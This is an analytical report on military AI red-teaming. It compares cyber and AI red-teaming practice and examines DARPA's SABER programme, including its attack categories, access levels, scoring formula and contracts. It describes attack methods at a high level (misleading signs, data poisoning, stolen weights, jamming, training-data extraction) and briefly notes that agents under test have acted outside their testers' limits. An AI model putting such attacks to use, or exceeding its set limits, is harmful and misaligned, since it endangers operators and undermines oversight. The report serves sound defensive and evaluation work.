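Flaws that no patch can remove are the hardest case for merging AI and cyber red-teaming, but cyber security has them too. Practitioners respond by patching the exploits they know of, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and putting several layers of defence around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a lasting AI flaw as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability, much as cyber security already keeps separate catalogues for types of weakness and particular vulnerabilities. An army could then close the finding on one deceptive road sign while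 keeping the class "deceptive signs" open.

This is a good way to keep records, and it stops an owner from reporting a problem as solved after one repair. Even so, most cyber findings end in a repair, while many AI findings end with the owner deciding how much risk to accept. Owners of models with public weights have even fewer options, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

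Some practitioners think AI differs in kind from ordinary software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, and they fear that cyber security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. In a panel discussion in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, Gavin Klondike called AI red-teaming "more holistic" than traditional red-teaming because it covers safety, ethics and the system's behaviour as well as security. Sinha and colleagues answer that an adversary does not care which profession a weakness belongs to. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system, and good controls can keep a system secure even when its model is insecure.

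That answer works for the AI pipeline, where an attacker may use a stolen password to reach the training data and then the model. It also works for showing the effect on the mission, which cyber teams already try to do. It is much weaker on attacks that need no break-in. The paper recommends new tools for machine vision but does not cover who would paint the vehicles, jam the sensors or run the trials outdoors. It recommends randomised tests and varied conditions for measuring failure rates but does not specify how many trials a team needs. Its only advice relevant to a system that fails in snow with no enemy present is the general advice to test for rare problems.

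A cyber team would therefore need at least four new skills: searching for inputs that mislead a model, designing trials and estimating rates from them, predicting what a sensor will record, and measuring how far operators rely on the output. Sinha and colleagues largely concede this, since they propose cyber teams "augmented with additional AI expertise". So the dispute is mostly about where these people should work and whose rules they should follow.

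They also assume that cyber red-teaming is mature. The body of knowledge is mature, but the US military's teams are short of staff, and the auditors' recommendations on the teams' number, training and tools are still open. If these teams took on AI work without more people, they would probably do neither job well.

### Earlier complaints about AI red-teaming

Three of the people behind the merger proposal had earlier worked on *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which examined six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. It found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what to report. Testers found harmful behaviour in every case, but no exercise led to a decision against releasing the model. Only half of the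 exercises produced public examples of that behaviour, and no organisation disclosed the full cost.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They still thought it worth keeping, because in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. The exercises all predate 2024, and the companies chose what to disclose, so the findings are a poor guide to what developers do now.

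Of the 104 research papers in their survey, 69 reported tests only for outputs whose harm people can dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with outputs that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaked private data or code with security holes. A defence ministry worried about leaked secrets will therefore find less of this research useful than it might expect from the total.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to the narrow focus on the model and propose red-teaming at two levels. Model-level red-teaming looks for the model's limits and for inputs that produce surprising results. System-level red-teaming follows the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the invented supply trucks, a red team would ask at inception whether the route needs self-driving vehicles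 at all, and at retirement who still holds the recordings of the route.

Findings at each level are meant to guide testing at the other. A model-level test might show that the truck misreads red signs in low sun, and the system-level team would then check whether any delivery passes such a sign when the sun is low. If none does, the testers can spend their time on something else.

Majumdar and colleagues also think that cyber teams narrowed red-teaming by making it purely adversarial. They want lawyers, managers and users to help question a plan's assumptions, which brings AI red-teaming closer to the decision-support red teams on military staffs. Defined that broadly, the term covers nearly all risk management and becomes as vague as the practice that Feffer and colleagues criticised. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their method. They also acknowledge that they draw heavily on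 cyber security, whose practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend on the people around them.

What follows from all three papers is a set of things an AI red team needs. Cyber practice supplies a starting point for each.

### Staff

An AI red team still needs people who can break into networks to reach an update server or a store of training data. It also needs people who have trained models and can search systematically for inputs that make them fail. For vehicles and weapons, it needs electronic-warfare specialists who know how to jam or deceive radios, radars and laser sensors. Cyber teams already attack some radio links, but these specialists can also predict what a receiver will pick up at a given distance and power.

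The team should also include people who use the system. A supervisor who has watched ten trucks on a map for a year knows which alarms everyone ignores and which wrong turns would stand out. Without such a person, the team may spend a week on an attack that any crew would notice at once.

Red-teaming a chatbot calls for specialists from outside cyber security. Sinha and colleagues suggest chemists or virologists to test whether it helps with weapons, and psychologists to test whether it harms users' mental health. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing outputs and offering them support afterwards, which cyber red teams seldom have to do.

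The Pentagon's job categories do not quite fit this mixture, because an AI red-teamer needs much of what two separate work roles require. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* describes someone who can find unlikely but serious risks in training data and turn operational requirements into tests. The Department of Defense's *8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) lists guidance for the other role, Red Team Specialist.

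Recruiting them will be difficult. According to the Association of Defense Communities' *'War Force' Pushes for Hiring AI Engineers* (2026), the department lost nearly 100,000 civilian workers in two years, and its new campaign offers AI engineers posts of no more than two years. That is short for someone who may first need to get a security clearance and learn how a weapon works.

Time on the task matters as much as skill. In the company exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, paid members of the public and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task and tended to return to the kinds of attack that worked quickly. Two of the developers had red teams work for six or seven months before release. A short public event can show that a model is easy to break, but it gives little evidence about attacks that take patience.

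### Intelligence on how adversaries attack AI

Cyber red teams get profiles of opponents from the Defense Intelligence Agency. For an AI red team, those profiles would have to cover counter-AI, the military term for techniques meant to degrade, deceive or steal an opponent's AI. The team would learn from such a profile whether the opponent has bought the same cameras, collects images of the vehicles, trains its own detectors or has a way into a supplier.

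MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It plays much the same role for AI as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue does for cyber security. Its entries are based partly on real attacks and partly on demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but is not evidence that a particular army plans to use it. A red team that chooses its methods only from ATLAS may therefore end up imitating other red teams.

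MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next US administration, called for an "AI science and technology intelligence" approach. Despite the name, the proposal is mostly for agencies to find experts in AI red-teaming who can test systems independently. It does not specify which agency should collect information on foreign counter-AI work.

When a team has no intelligence about the likely opponent, it has to assume one and justify the choice. Researchers covered in the survey by Feffer and colleagues made widely different assumptions. Some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data or has enough computing power to search for attacks automatically. The same system could look safe under one assumption and unsafe under another, so the report should state the assumed opponent alongside the failure rate.

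### Access levels

Cyber red teams usually start outside the target system and have to gain access themselves, and how far they get is one of their results. An AI red team has more reason to ask for access at the start. Access here means how much the team knows about the target, and it ranges from full access to the model (white box) to almost none (hidden box). A team with full access can calculate which small changes to an image would most reduce the model's confidence, while a team with almost none can only try inputs and watch what the system does.

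Testing with full access shows how badly the system can fail. Testing with restricted access gives a better estimate of what a particular opponent could achieve, and the two results can differ widely. But a team with restricted access may also find little because it ran out of time.

A red team can sensibly start by looking for weaknesses with full access, then repeat the attack using only what the opponent could know. For example, the team can train a substitute model on public images, design a sign that fools it, and try that sign on the real truck. If the truck runs on a model with public weights, the restricted test adds little because the opponent has full access too.

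The testers in the six company exercises mostly worked through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Some experts also received versions without safeguards. Developers who used language models as the attackers usually needed full access to the weights. A government that buys a model from a company will get none of this access unless the contract requires it, so it has to know what its red team needs before it buys. For a cyber test, the equivalent clause would mostly concern permission to attack.

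### Test ranges and classified computing

A cyber team can do much of its work on the live network or a copy of it. An AI red team that attacks a drone or a truck needs land, weather, vehicles and permission to jam, dazzle and paint. It also needs instruments that record the sensor's input at each moment, so that the team can work out why the model failed.

The number of trials quickly becomes a problem. A range that allows 20 runs a day would need 15 days for the 300 runs without a failure that suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent, and 150 days for the 3,000 that suggest a rate below 0.1 per cent. In principle, the count starts again when the developers retrain the model. Most trials therefore have to be simulated, with enough outdoor runs to check that the simulation is accurate.

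In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E recommended that the services keep investing in ranges that combine live aircraft and ground threats with simulated weapons. It wanted them to connect more autonomous systems to these ranges, model electronic warfare better, and improve how they insert virtual threats into live systems. Virtual threats save a great deal of money, but when testing AI, it matters where testers insert them. A false target inserted into the data link bypasses the lens, so it cannot show whether netting or paint would work against the camera.

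An AI red team also needs the kind of processors that developers use for training, so that it can search for attacks. The training data, the weights and the successful attacks may all be secret. For example, a pattern that reliably hides a vehicle from an army's own detector would be valuable to an enemy. The team therefore needs these processors on a classified network, which a cyber team can often do without.

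### Repeatable tools

Cyber teams can download Kali Linux or Metasploit, two widely used collections of attack software, and run common attacks within minutes. Sinha and colleagues found nothing comparable for AI in 2025. Most open tools were research code that nobody maintained regularly, and they tested attacks on the model but not on the software around it. Companies were selling products, but it was unclear how widely they were used. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI teams share their tools, connect them to existing cyber tools, and build in logs, safety controls and a way to repeat tests exactly.

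The tools also have to repeat attacks in bulk. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises teams to run the same prompt many times and report the risk as a probability. The team needs to keep its old attacks working so that it can rerun them each time the model is retrained.

*Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that automated tools cannot decide which failures are worth testing for. People may also have to assess the results, as at one public event where a team of judges spent a whole weekend going through the submitted reports by hand. This is somewhat easier for military testers working on a tank detector, because they can check whether the picture contained a tank. If a chatbot summarises intelligence, someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the summary is misleading.

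### Rules of engagement for systems that can act

The rules of engagement for a cyber operation mainly limit what the red team does. When the target can steer, shoot, send messages or run commands, the rules must also limit what the target may do after the attack succeeds. The invented trucks needed a safety driver for this reason. For a software agent, the equivalent is accounts that cannot reach real people or outside networks, a record of every action, and someone with the authority and means to stop it.

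Secrecy also becomes harder. In a vehicle trial, the safety driver has to know that something may go wrong, as trusted agents do in a cyber exercise, but the supervisor whose reactions the team is measuring should not. The rules must specify who can interrupt the trial and how to treat the result if they do, because an early intervention can make a bad failure look harmless.

Cleanup also differs from cyber practice. If the trucks' recordings go back into training, somebody has to remove the staged scenes first, or the red team will have poisoned its own side's model. The team should also withhold some of its successful signs from the developers, so that the next test includes signs the model was not trained on.

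An agent can also cause harm when the red team has not deceived it. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, where the danger comes from someone the organisation already trusts. In 2025 they judged that systems acting against their developers' intentions had so far posed very little risk, or had posed a risk only in artificial settings. Agents under test have since acted outside the limits their testers set, so the rules should cover this possibility.

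### Independence and the authority to delay

The people who built a model know where it is weak, but they have reasons not to test those weaknesses. MITRE recommended that independent parties red-team every high-risk system before a federal agency acquires it and again during use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly urges the Pentagon to move from vendor-led to department-led testing, with red-teaming before deployment. Cyber practice already has a model for this independence, since an outside agency certifies the teams and the operational testing office is independent by law.

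Independence conflicts with access, however. An outside team depends on the developer for weights, training records and explanations, and a developer who expects a hostile report has little reason to share more than it must. Sinha and colleagues propose that both sides agree to certain duties. The host would set the scope, give legal protection to testers who act in good faith and permit publication after a delay. The red team would stay within the scope and follow the agreed procedure for disclosing its findings. In defence, the findings would often have to go to other programmes that use the same model rather than to the public.

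Few red teams of any kind can stop a system from going into service. A cyber team only reports its findings, and someone else decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feffer and colleagues argue that a team inside the organisation may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to enforce it. They suggest mixed teams and a duty to disclose what the team recommended and what the owner did about it.

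It would be better for an official outside the programme to set a maximum failure rate before the test, and to hold the system back if it exceeds that rate, than to give the red team a veto. Without a limit set in advance, almost any result can look acceptable when a deadline is close. A red-team veto would create new problems because the team sees a system's weaknesses more clearly than the consequences of going without it. A MITRE memo proposed offices to oversee red-teaming, including the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for the Pentagon, in consultation with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The memo would make these offices answerable for results but would not give them the power to stop a purchase.

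Political pressure favours speed. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026) describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as a demand for rapid experimentation and the removal of barriers. A red team that can delay fielding is such a barrier, so it will need someone senior to protect it.

### Reports that end in a limit on use

Many AI findings will lead to an operating limit rather than the repair that would follow a cyber finding. For the supply trucks, this might be the rule about approving detours or a ban on unsupervised runs in the hour before sunset.

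Such a limit depends on how well people follow it, so the red team's report must reach the crews in a form they can use, which is difficult if the details are secret. The red team should also return to check whether supervisors examine each detour or approve them all out of habit. Although a cyber finding can be closed for good, an operating limit needs another test whenever the model, the route or the likely opponent changes.

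An AI red team's report needs to give more context than a list of exploits does. Feffer and colleagues want it to cover at least the resources the team used, whether the team met its goals, what the system's owner will do about the findings, and which other tests the system has had. They also ask for the important risks the team knowingly left out. With each failure rate, the report should give the conditions, the number of trials, the access level and the assumed opponent. MITRE recommends treating a system as "safer" in the areas the team examined, never as safe in general.

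Some findings also matter to other owners of the same or similar models. Researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data from its chatbot. According to Feffer and colleagues, the company changed the product only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after the first notice. Sinha and colleagues say that Google later released models with the same weakness. Armed forces face the same problem when several programmes build on one commercial model, because a report kept within the programme that paid for the test does not protect the others.

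### Where to put the people

A government can set up separate AI red teams, place AI specialists in its cyber teams, or hire contractors. Nobody seems to have compared the three in a trial, so the choice rests on reasoning and a few examples.

Separate teams make it easier to recruit machine-learning specialists, and their members can apply what they learn on one system to the next. Microsoft has such a team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on its work and describes AI red-teaming as emulating real attacks on complete systems, which suggests that a separate team need not test only models. But Microsoft's team tests the company's own products and can talk to the engineers who made them. A military team would deal with many suppliers, and it would have to get its own certification to enter defence networks or borrow a cyber team each time.

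AI specialists inside a cyber team work under its existing certification, rules and links to the intelligence services. They can also follow an attack from the network to the AI model, for example by stealing a model through the network and using it to design a roadside sign that fools it. Sinha and colleagues would accept either this arrangement or its reverse, an AI team with added cyber specialists. The main danger is isolation, because a single machine-learning engineer among a dozen network attackers has nobody to check their work and will probably be moved to other tasks, such as helping with passwords, when the team is busy.

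Contractors can supply rare skills quickly, and they have no career inside the programme they are testing that could bias their report. However, they may want the programme's next contract, which can have the same effect. They also need clearances, and they take their experience with them when they leave. Since none of the organisations in the study by Feffer and colleagues published full costs, a government has little basis for judging whether a bid is too high or too low for the work.

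For vehicles and weapons, it is probably best to place AI specialists in certified cyber teams and support them from a small central group. That group would maintain the tools, keep the library of attacks, run the classified computing and give the specialists colleagues to consult. Contractors could supply missing expertise, such as knowledge of an unusual sensor. For a chatbot with no connection to weapons or other important systems, a separate AI team could do most of the work alone, and would need cyber specialists mainly to test the accounts, databases and software tools the chatbot can reach.

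## SABER, DARPA's programme to build an AI red team for vehicles and drones

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a two-year programme to build an AI red team and test it in the field. DARPA is forming the team from contractors, government laboratories and military operators. The team is to attack a self-driving ground vehicle first, then a drone. DARPA wants to know how much an enemy could gain by attacking the AI in systems that the armed forces could field within one to three years. It also wants a method that other military red teams can copy.

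### The gap in 2025

Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, came to DARPA from the Army Cyber Institute. His slide presentation for possible bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), compares the Pentagon's procedures for testing cyber security and AI security. The cyber procedure has six phases. In the first three, testers work out what security the system needs, map its attack surface, and work with the developers to find weaknesses. In the fourth, a red team attacks the system while it is still in development. The last two are the cooperative and adversarial phases of operational testing.

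For AI, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three phases and nothing for the other three. He also listed what an AI red team would need before it could fill in the missing phases: rules for certifying and accrediting it, a test ground for combined physical, digital and cyber attacks, adequate tools, and tested procedures for using those tools.

Bastian states in the slides that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the formal call for proposals, refers only to the lack of a "well-developed capability". This weaker claim is easier to believe, because a single classified test somewhere in the armed forces would disprove Bastian's, and DARPA had a reason to describe the gap as wide.

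### What DARPA means by an AI red team

In its call for proposals, DARPA defines an AI red team as a group of experts who emulate a potential adversary to assess the vulnerabilities of the AI-related parts of a system's pipeline. The team succeeds when it causes an "AI attack effect", which means it degrades or stops the system's operation by manipulating the AI's output. An "AI kill chain" is the sequence of steps that leads to such an effect.

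DARPA sorts the attack methods into four groups, abbreviated as PACE: physical changes to the environment, adversarial AI (inputs computed to mislead a model), cyber warfare, and electronic warfare. Bastian marked eight points along the AI pipeline where an attacker could use these methods, from the terrain in front of the sensor to the stored training data.

Unlike military cyber practice, this definition does not require the team to copy a particular opponent, and DARPA has not publicly named one for SABER. The team looks for any attack that works within a limited time and budget. That suits a programme meant to develop methods, but the results will show what a capable attacker could do, and a commander facing a particular enemy will still need to ask whether that enemy could do the same.

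### Why DARPA distrusts laboratory attacks

Researchers have published many successful attacks on AI models, but DARPA thinks the results may mislead the armed forces. Most of the experiments gave the attacker full access to the model's weights, without addressing how an enemy would obtain them or get an altered input to a model running inside a vehicle.

The experiments also gave the attacker full control of the input, often a single image that reached the model unaltered. In the field, the drone and its target both move, so the distance and viewing angle keep changing. Light and weather vary, printed surfaces reflect glare, and the camera's own software processes the picture before the model receives it. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as a high upper bound and leaves open how close an enemy could come to it. The road tests by Wang and colleagues support this view, since the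 attacks they reproduced did far worse on commercial cars than in the original papers.

However, an enemy can combine attacks, and the combination could be more dangerous than the upper bound for any single attack. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that nobody has fully explored such combinations. A red team might use cyber access to copy a model's weights, use the weights to design a pattern that misleads the camera, and use electronic warfare against another sensor that would have revealed the error. A laboratory test of the pattern alone would miss this combined effect. Laboratory work could therefore overstate the danger from each method but understate the danger from all of them together, and only a test of the whole system can show which error is larger.

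### Who attacks and who supplies the target

DARPA divides the participants into three technical teams. The contractors form Technical Team 1. Several of them develop attack techniques, each specialising in an area such as high-quality printing, light projection, offensive cyber or electronic warfare. One contractor combines these techniques into a single toolkit.

Technical Team 2 consists of the developers of the vehicle and the drone, who provide their existing systems as targets. Technical Team 3 is a government team, which may include national laboratories, university-affiliated research centres and the government's own experts. It plans the exercises, works out the kill chains, carries out the attacks and measures the results. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, counts the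 contractors and the government team together as the AI red team.

DARPA told bidders that a company with only offensive cyber skills could compete, because DARPA itself would put specialists from different companies together. Few bidders could have supplied a complete red team. This arrangement brings in most of the skills that a cyber red team would lack.

The programme's weak point is independence, because the government team both carries out the attacks and assesses how well they worked, which gives it a stake in the results. Cyber testing keeps these jobs further apart, since a certified team attacks and DOT&E judges the system. The overlap does limited harm in a research programme, but a permanent AI red team should not copy it.

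DARPA also wants the toolkit to remain useful after the red team's members leave. Bastian ultimately wants a software agent that takes in information about a system's AI pipeline and recommends which techniques to try on it. This might help a small team cover more systems, though the agent could only recommend techniques already in the toolkit.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

In the ground exercise, the vehicle's developers try to get it across difficult terrain to a goal as fast as they can, and the red team tries to slow it down. The red team interferes with perception, the part of the software that works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. If perception becomes uncertain or wrong, the planning software may slow the vehicle or choose a worse route. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR and radar. Misleading one camera may achieve little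 if the other sensors correct the error, and DARPA told bidders that they would have to consider effects on several sensors.

The drone exercise was prompted by jamming. Developers are giving drones enough autonomy to finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. The red team can cut the link too, but that alone should not stop such a drone, so the team must also mislead the AI that takes over. The main measure of the team's success is the share of missions the drone fails to complete. The drone is likely to have only ordinary and thermal cameras, so it would have fewer ways to notice a deception than the ground vehicle.

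Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. The contractors' new techniques come in from the second experiment. The developers also run a working copy of the process for training and retraining the model, so the red team can try to poison the data. DARPA would not guarantee that the developers will train on the poisoned data, which is sensible because an enemy would have no guarantee either.

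Under the call for proposals, the team gets no passwords, no sensors with backdoors already installed and no model weights before the attack. In its answers to bidders, DARPA added that the experiments would cover four access levels: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. With grey-box access, the team knows part of the model. With black-box access, it can submit inputs and see the results but cannot inspect the model. White-box access normally includes the weights, so the two statements are compatible if the white-box trials are separate runs for comparison. Those comparisons may be SABER's most useful product, because they would show how much protection an army gains by keeping its weights secret.

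DARPA also plans to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are and to account for the decisions of a person supervising the system. That would partly address the National Academies' complaint that it was poorly understood how attacks affect people and AI working together.

Bastian chose two systems that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement, and he expects procedures that work on both to apply to new systems. Success on only two systems would be weak evidence for that. The vehicle and the drone also differ in so many ways that if a method works on one and fails on the other, the team may not be able to tell why.

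### Attacks that count and attacks that do not

SABER covers attacks that make the AI fail by any method, including cyberattacks and radio attacks. It excludes attacks that only disable a computer or a radio, even if the attacker used AI to carry them out.

DARPA gives the steering of an autonomous vehicle as an example. The red team may break in and copy the model's weights to prepare a better attack. It may also change the weights or the sensor data so that the AI steers the wrong way. It may not take over the steering directly, because the AI would then play no part in the failure. The team may also attack the software that hosts the model and the links that carry its data, provided the AI plays a part in the failure. It may not attack the developers' command-and-control computers.

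The boundary is less clear in some cases. One bidder asked about an attack in which the AI's output stays correct but triggers a fault in the software that receives it. DARPA said this was acceptable if the attack had the intended operational effect. But it answered a similar question by saying it had no interest in creating cyber effects. The government team will presumably have to decide such cases one by one.

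The boundary is useful because if the vehicle slows down during an attack that stays within it, the cause lies in the AI, and the result adds to what is known about AI security. But an enemy would take the easiest route, an argument Sinha and colleagues make against teams that attack only the model. SABER will not show whether deceiving the AI is quicker or cheaper than seizing the steering or jamming the radio, and an army needs that comparison to decide where to spend money on protection. The army could make the comparison by sending a conventional cyber red team against the same vehicle and recording the time and cost in the same way.

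### How DARPA scores the red team

The programme has one main measure, AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without it. A vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 16 under attack has P = 0.8. T is the time the team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, including computing. DARPA scales both to between zero and one, using a procedure it will settle after the baseline experiment. The three θ values weight the quantities by importance. They add up to one and may differ between the two exercises.

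The red team wants P, T and C to be small, so a higher ARTE is better for the red team. ARTE has a minimum of one, when all three equal one, and no upper limit.

The targets are a 10 per cent increase over the baseline in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9. Bastian's slides call the 20 per cent target the "metric" and the other two "goals", which suggests that DARPA will treat the month 6 target as the firmest requirement.

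DARPA has published no weights or scores, so the following numbers are illustrative. With weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the sum in the formula for the baseline attack is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.65, and 1 / 0.65 is about 1.54.

| Illustrative attack | P | T | C | ARTE | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.54 | – |
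| Stronger, at the same time and cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.00 | +30% |
| No effect, but fast and cheap | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.82 | +18% |

The stronger attack halves the vehicle's speed and meets the targets for months 3 and 6. To meet the month 9 target with the same time and cost, the team would have to cut the speed to about 43 per cent of normal, or 8.6 kilometres an hour.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the scoring. An attack that has no effect on the vehicle still beats the baseline and the month 3 target, because the team delivered it quickly and cheaply. If its time and cost fell to zero, it would score 2.00, the same as the attack that halves the speed.

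A larger weight on performance reduces the problem. With these figures and equal weights for time and cost, the useless attack scores below the baseline only if the weight on performance is more than two-thirds. A simpler remedy would be to score an attack only if it reduces performance by some minimum amount. Bastian's chart of the metric marks off a "feasible region", which might serve this purpose, but gives no threshold.

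Bastian's slides also appear to contain two errors. The first is in the formula for the drone, which divides the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this would make P rise as the attack improved. If the drone normally completes 80 per cent of its missions and an attack makes all of them fail, P would be 1.25 instead of zero. The definition in the call for proposals avoids this problem. The second is the description of the inverse of ARTE as a proxy for security risk. The inverse falls as attacks get better, so a low value would mean a high risk.

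Even with sound definitions, a week of trials may be too short to detect the smaller gains. Suppose the drone completes 80 per cent of its missions undisturbed and 64 per cent under the baseline attack, which again gives P = 0.8. At the time and cost in the table, the team must cut the completion rate to about 55 per cent to raise ARTE by 10 per cent. If the range allows 20 attacked missions a day for seven days, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two such experiments is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 9-point drop the team is trying to show. Dividing the missions among four access levels would double the margin for each level.

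Average speed is also an incomplete measure of harm. An attack that sends a supply vehicle to the wrong place may not change its speed, and a slow vehicle may still deliver on time. The drone exercise uses a better measure, completed missions.

### Contracts, calendar and results

DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to the official notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs because the research was too uncertain for a fixed price. *HR001126CE029* (2026), a page on the contract-data site HigherGov, lists a second award with the same start date, worth up to $4,699,075, to Lockheed Martin, and records 51 bids. On 4 May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks, with Scientific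 Systems Company as its partner.

The three contracts total about $12.6 million. That does not cover the government team or the vehicles, and there may be other contracts. The announcements do not identify the contractor that will build the common toolkit.

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025. It then gave bidders almost another month, moving the deadline from 6 May to 3 June, as Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) reported. BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), which matches the programme's planned length of 24 months. If February 2026 was month 1, the original schedule gives these dates:

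| Stage | Programme months | Likely dates | Likely experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February–May 2026 | – |
| Ground vehicle | 5–13 | June 2026–February 2027 | June, August and November 2026, February 2027 |
| Drone | 14–22 | March–November 2027 | March, May, August and November 2027 |
| Wrap-up | 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 | – |

DARPA has not confirmed these dates. Kitware announced its contract only in May, and if DARPA waited for all the contractors to sign before starting the programme, every date would be up to three months later. If the earlier dates are right, the red team has already run the baseline experiment and the first experiment with new tools.

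SABER's design for operational AI red-teaming is public, but as of early October 2026 no results appear to be, including any measured rate at which attacks succeed. This is weak evidence about how the programme is going, because DARPA must approve any publication and much of the work is classified.

### What the programme leaves out

SABER covers only discriminative models. DARPA told bidders to expect small models on the drone and confirmed that language models and other large general-purpose models were out of scope. Bastian explained to SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield systems. This division was reasonable in 2025, but it leaves a gap for vehicles that use a vision-language model to read signs or plan a route, because they combine both kinds of model. Burbano and colleagues have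 already misled such a robotic vehicle.

Developing defences is also outside SABER's scope. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked on defences for machine-learning models. SABER's red team will share its findings with the developers, but the programme does not fund work to make the systems more robust. The headline of Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) suggests protective work, however, and Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect against attacks, though it goes on to describe attack techniques and evaluation tools.

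SABER's focus on attack also means that repairs could lower its score. If the developers fixed a weakness between two experiments, the system would be safer, but the red team would probably be less effective and could miss its performance target. DARPA can avoid this by keeping the system unchanged during an exercise, but then nobody tests the repairs. The Pentagon has left some weaknesses found by its cyber red teams unrepaired for years, so it has reason to plan the repairs and a second test before the programme ends.

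Secrecy limits what others can learn from SABER. Participants in the field experiments need a clearance at the Secret level or higher, and foreign organisations cannot take part. Some secrecy about successful attacks on the Pentagon's own systems is unavoidable. DARPA also told bidders that ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope, so the same techniques may have an offensive use. But outside researchers will not be able to check the scores unless DARPA releases at least the weights, the number of trials and the access levels.

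SABER excludes techniques classified above Secret, so the red team may have to leave out some of the government's best methods. A hostile state would not face that restriction, so SABER could underestimate what the strongest opponents can do.

DARPA hopes the methods will be taken over by organisations including DOT&E, Cyber Command and the Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which already runs a cyber red team. They should receive a toolkit, written procedures and estimates of risk. Bastian listed the lack of rules for certifying AI red teams among the main gaps, but the published plans do not include any. The Pentagon would still have to write them before AI red teams could work under the same controls as its cyber teams.

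## Which US military bodies test AI as an adversary would

Apart from SABER, a temporary research programme, no US military body has publicly shown that it has a team for attacking AI-enabled vehicles and weapons as an enemy would. Several bodies do part of this work. The Army Cyber Institute has built a tool for attacking models, the Chief Digital and AI Office develops testing rules for the whole department, and NSA publishes security advice. The services' test commands run the trials, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, judges the results.

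For some of these gaps, an official or an auditor has said that the people, methods or tools are missing. For the others, the only evidence is the lack of a public record, which is weaker because much of this work would be secret if it existed.

### The gap in 2021

In September 2021, Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, called for a Defense Department AI red team. She had recently completed a research fellowship at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on attacks against machine learning. The proposed team would assess the department's algorithms, demonstrate their weaknesses and recommend improvements. It would also give research laboratories, allies and other agencies a single point of contact. She expected the team to lack technical skill at first and to rely on contractors. But she wanted the department to lead and staff it because she thought some parts of warfare should not be left to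 outsiders.

Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, told a conference that month that DeHenre had returned from her fellowship and asked which office defended the service's algorithms. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* gives O'Brien's reply as "that organization doesn't exist in the Air Force. You're it!" Such an office would probably have fallen within O'Brien's field, so her account is good evidence that the Air Force had none, but she was not speaking for the rest of the department.

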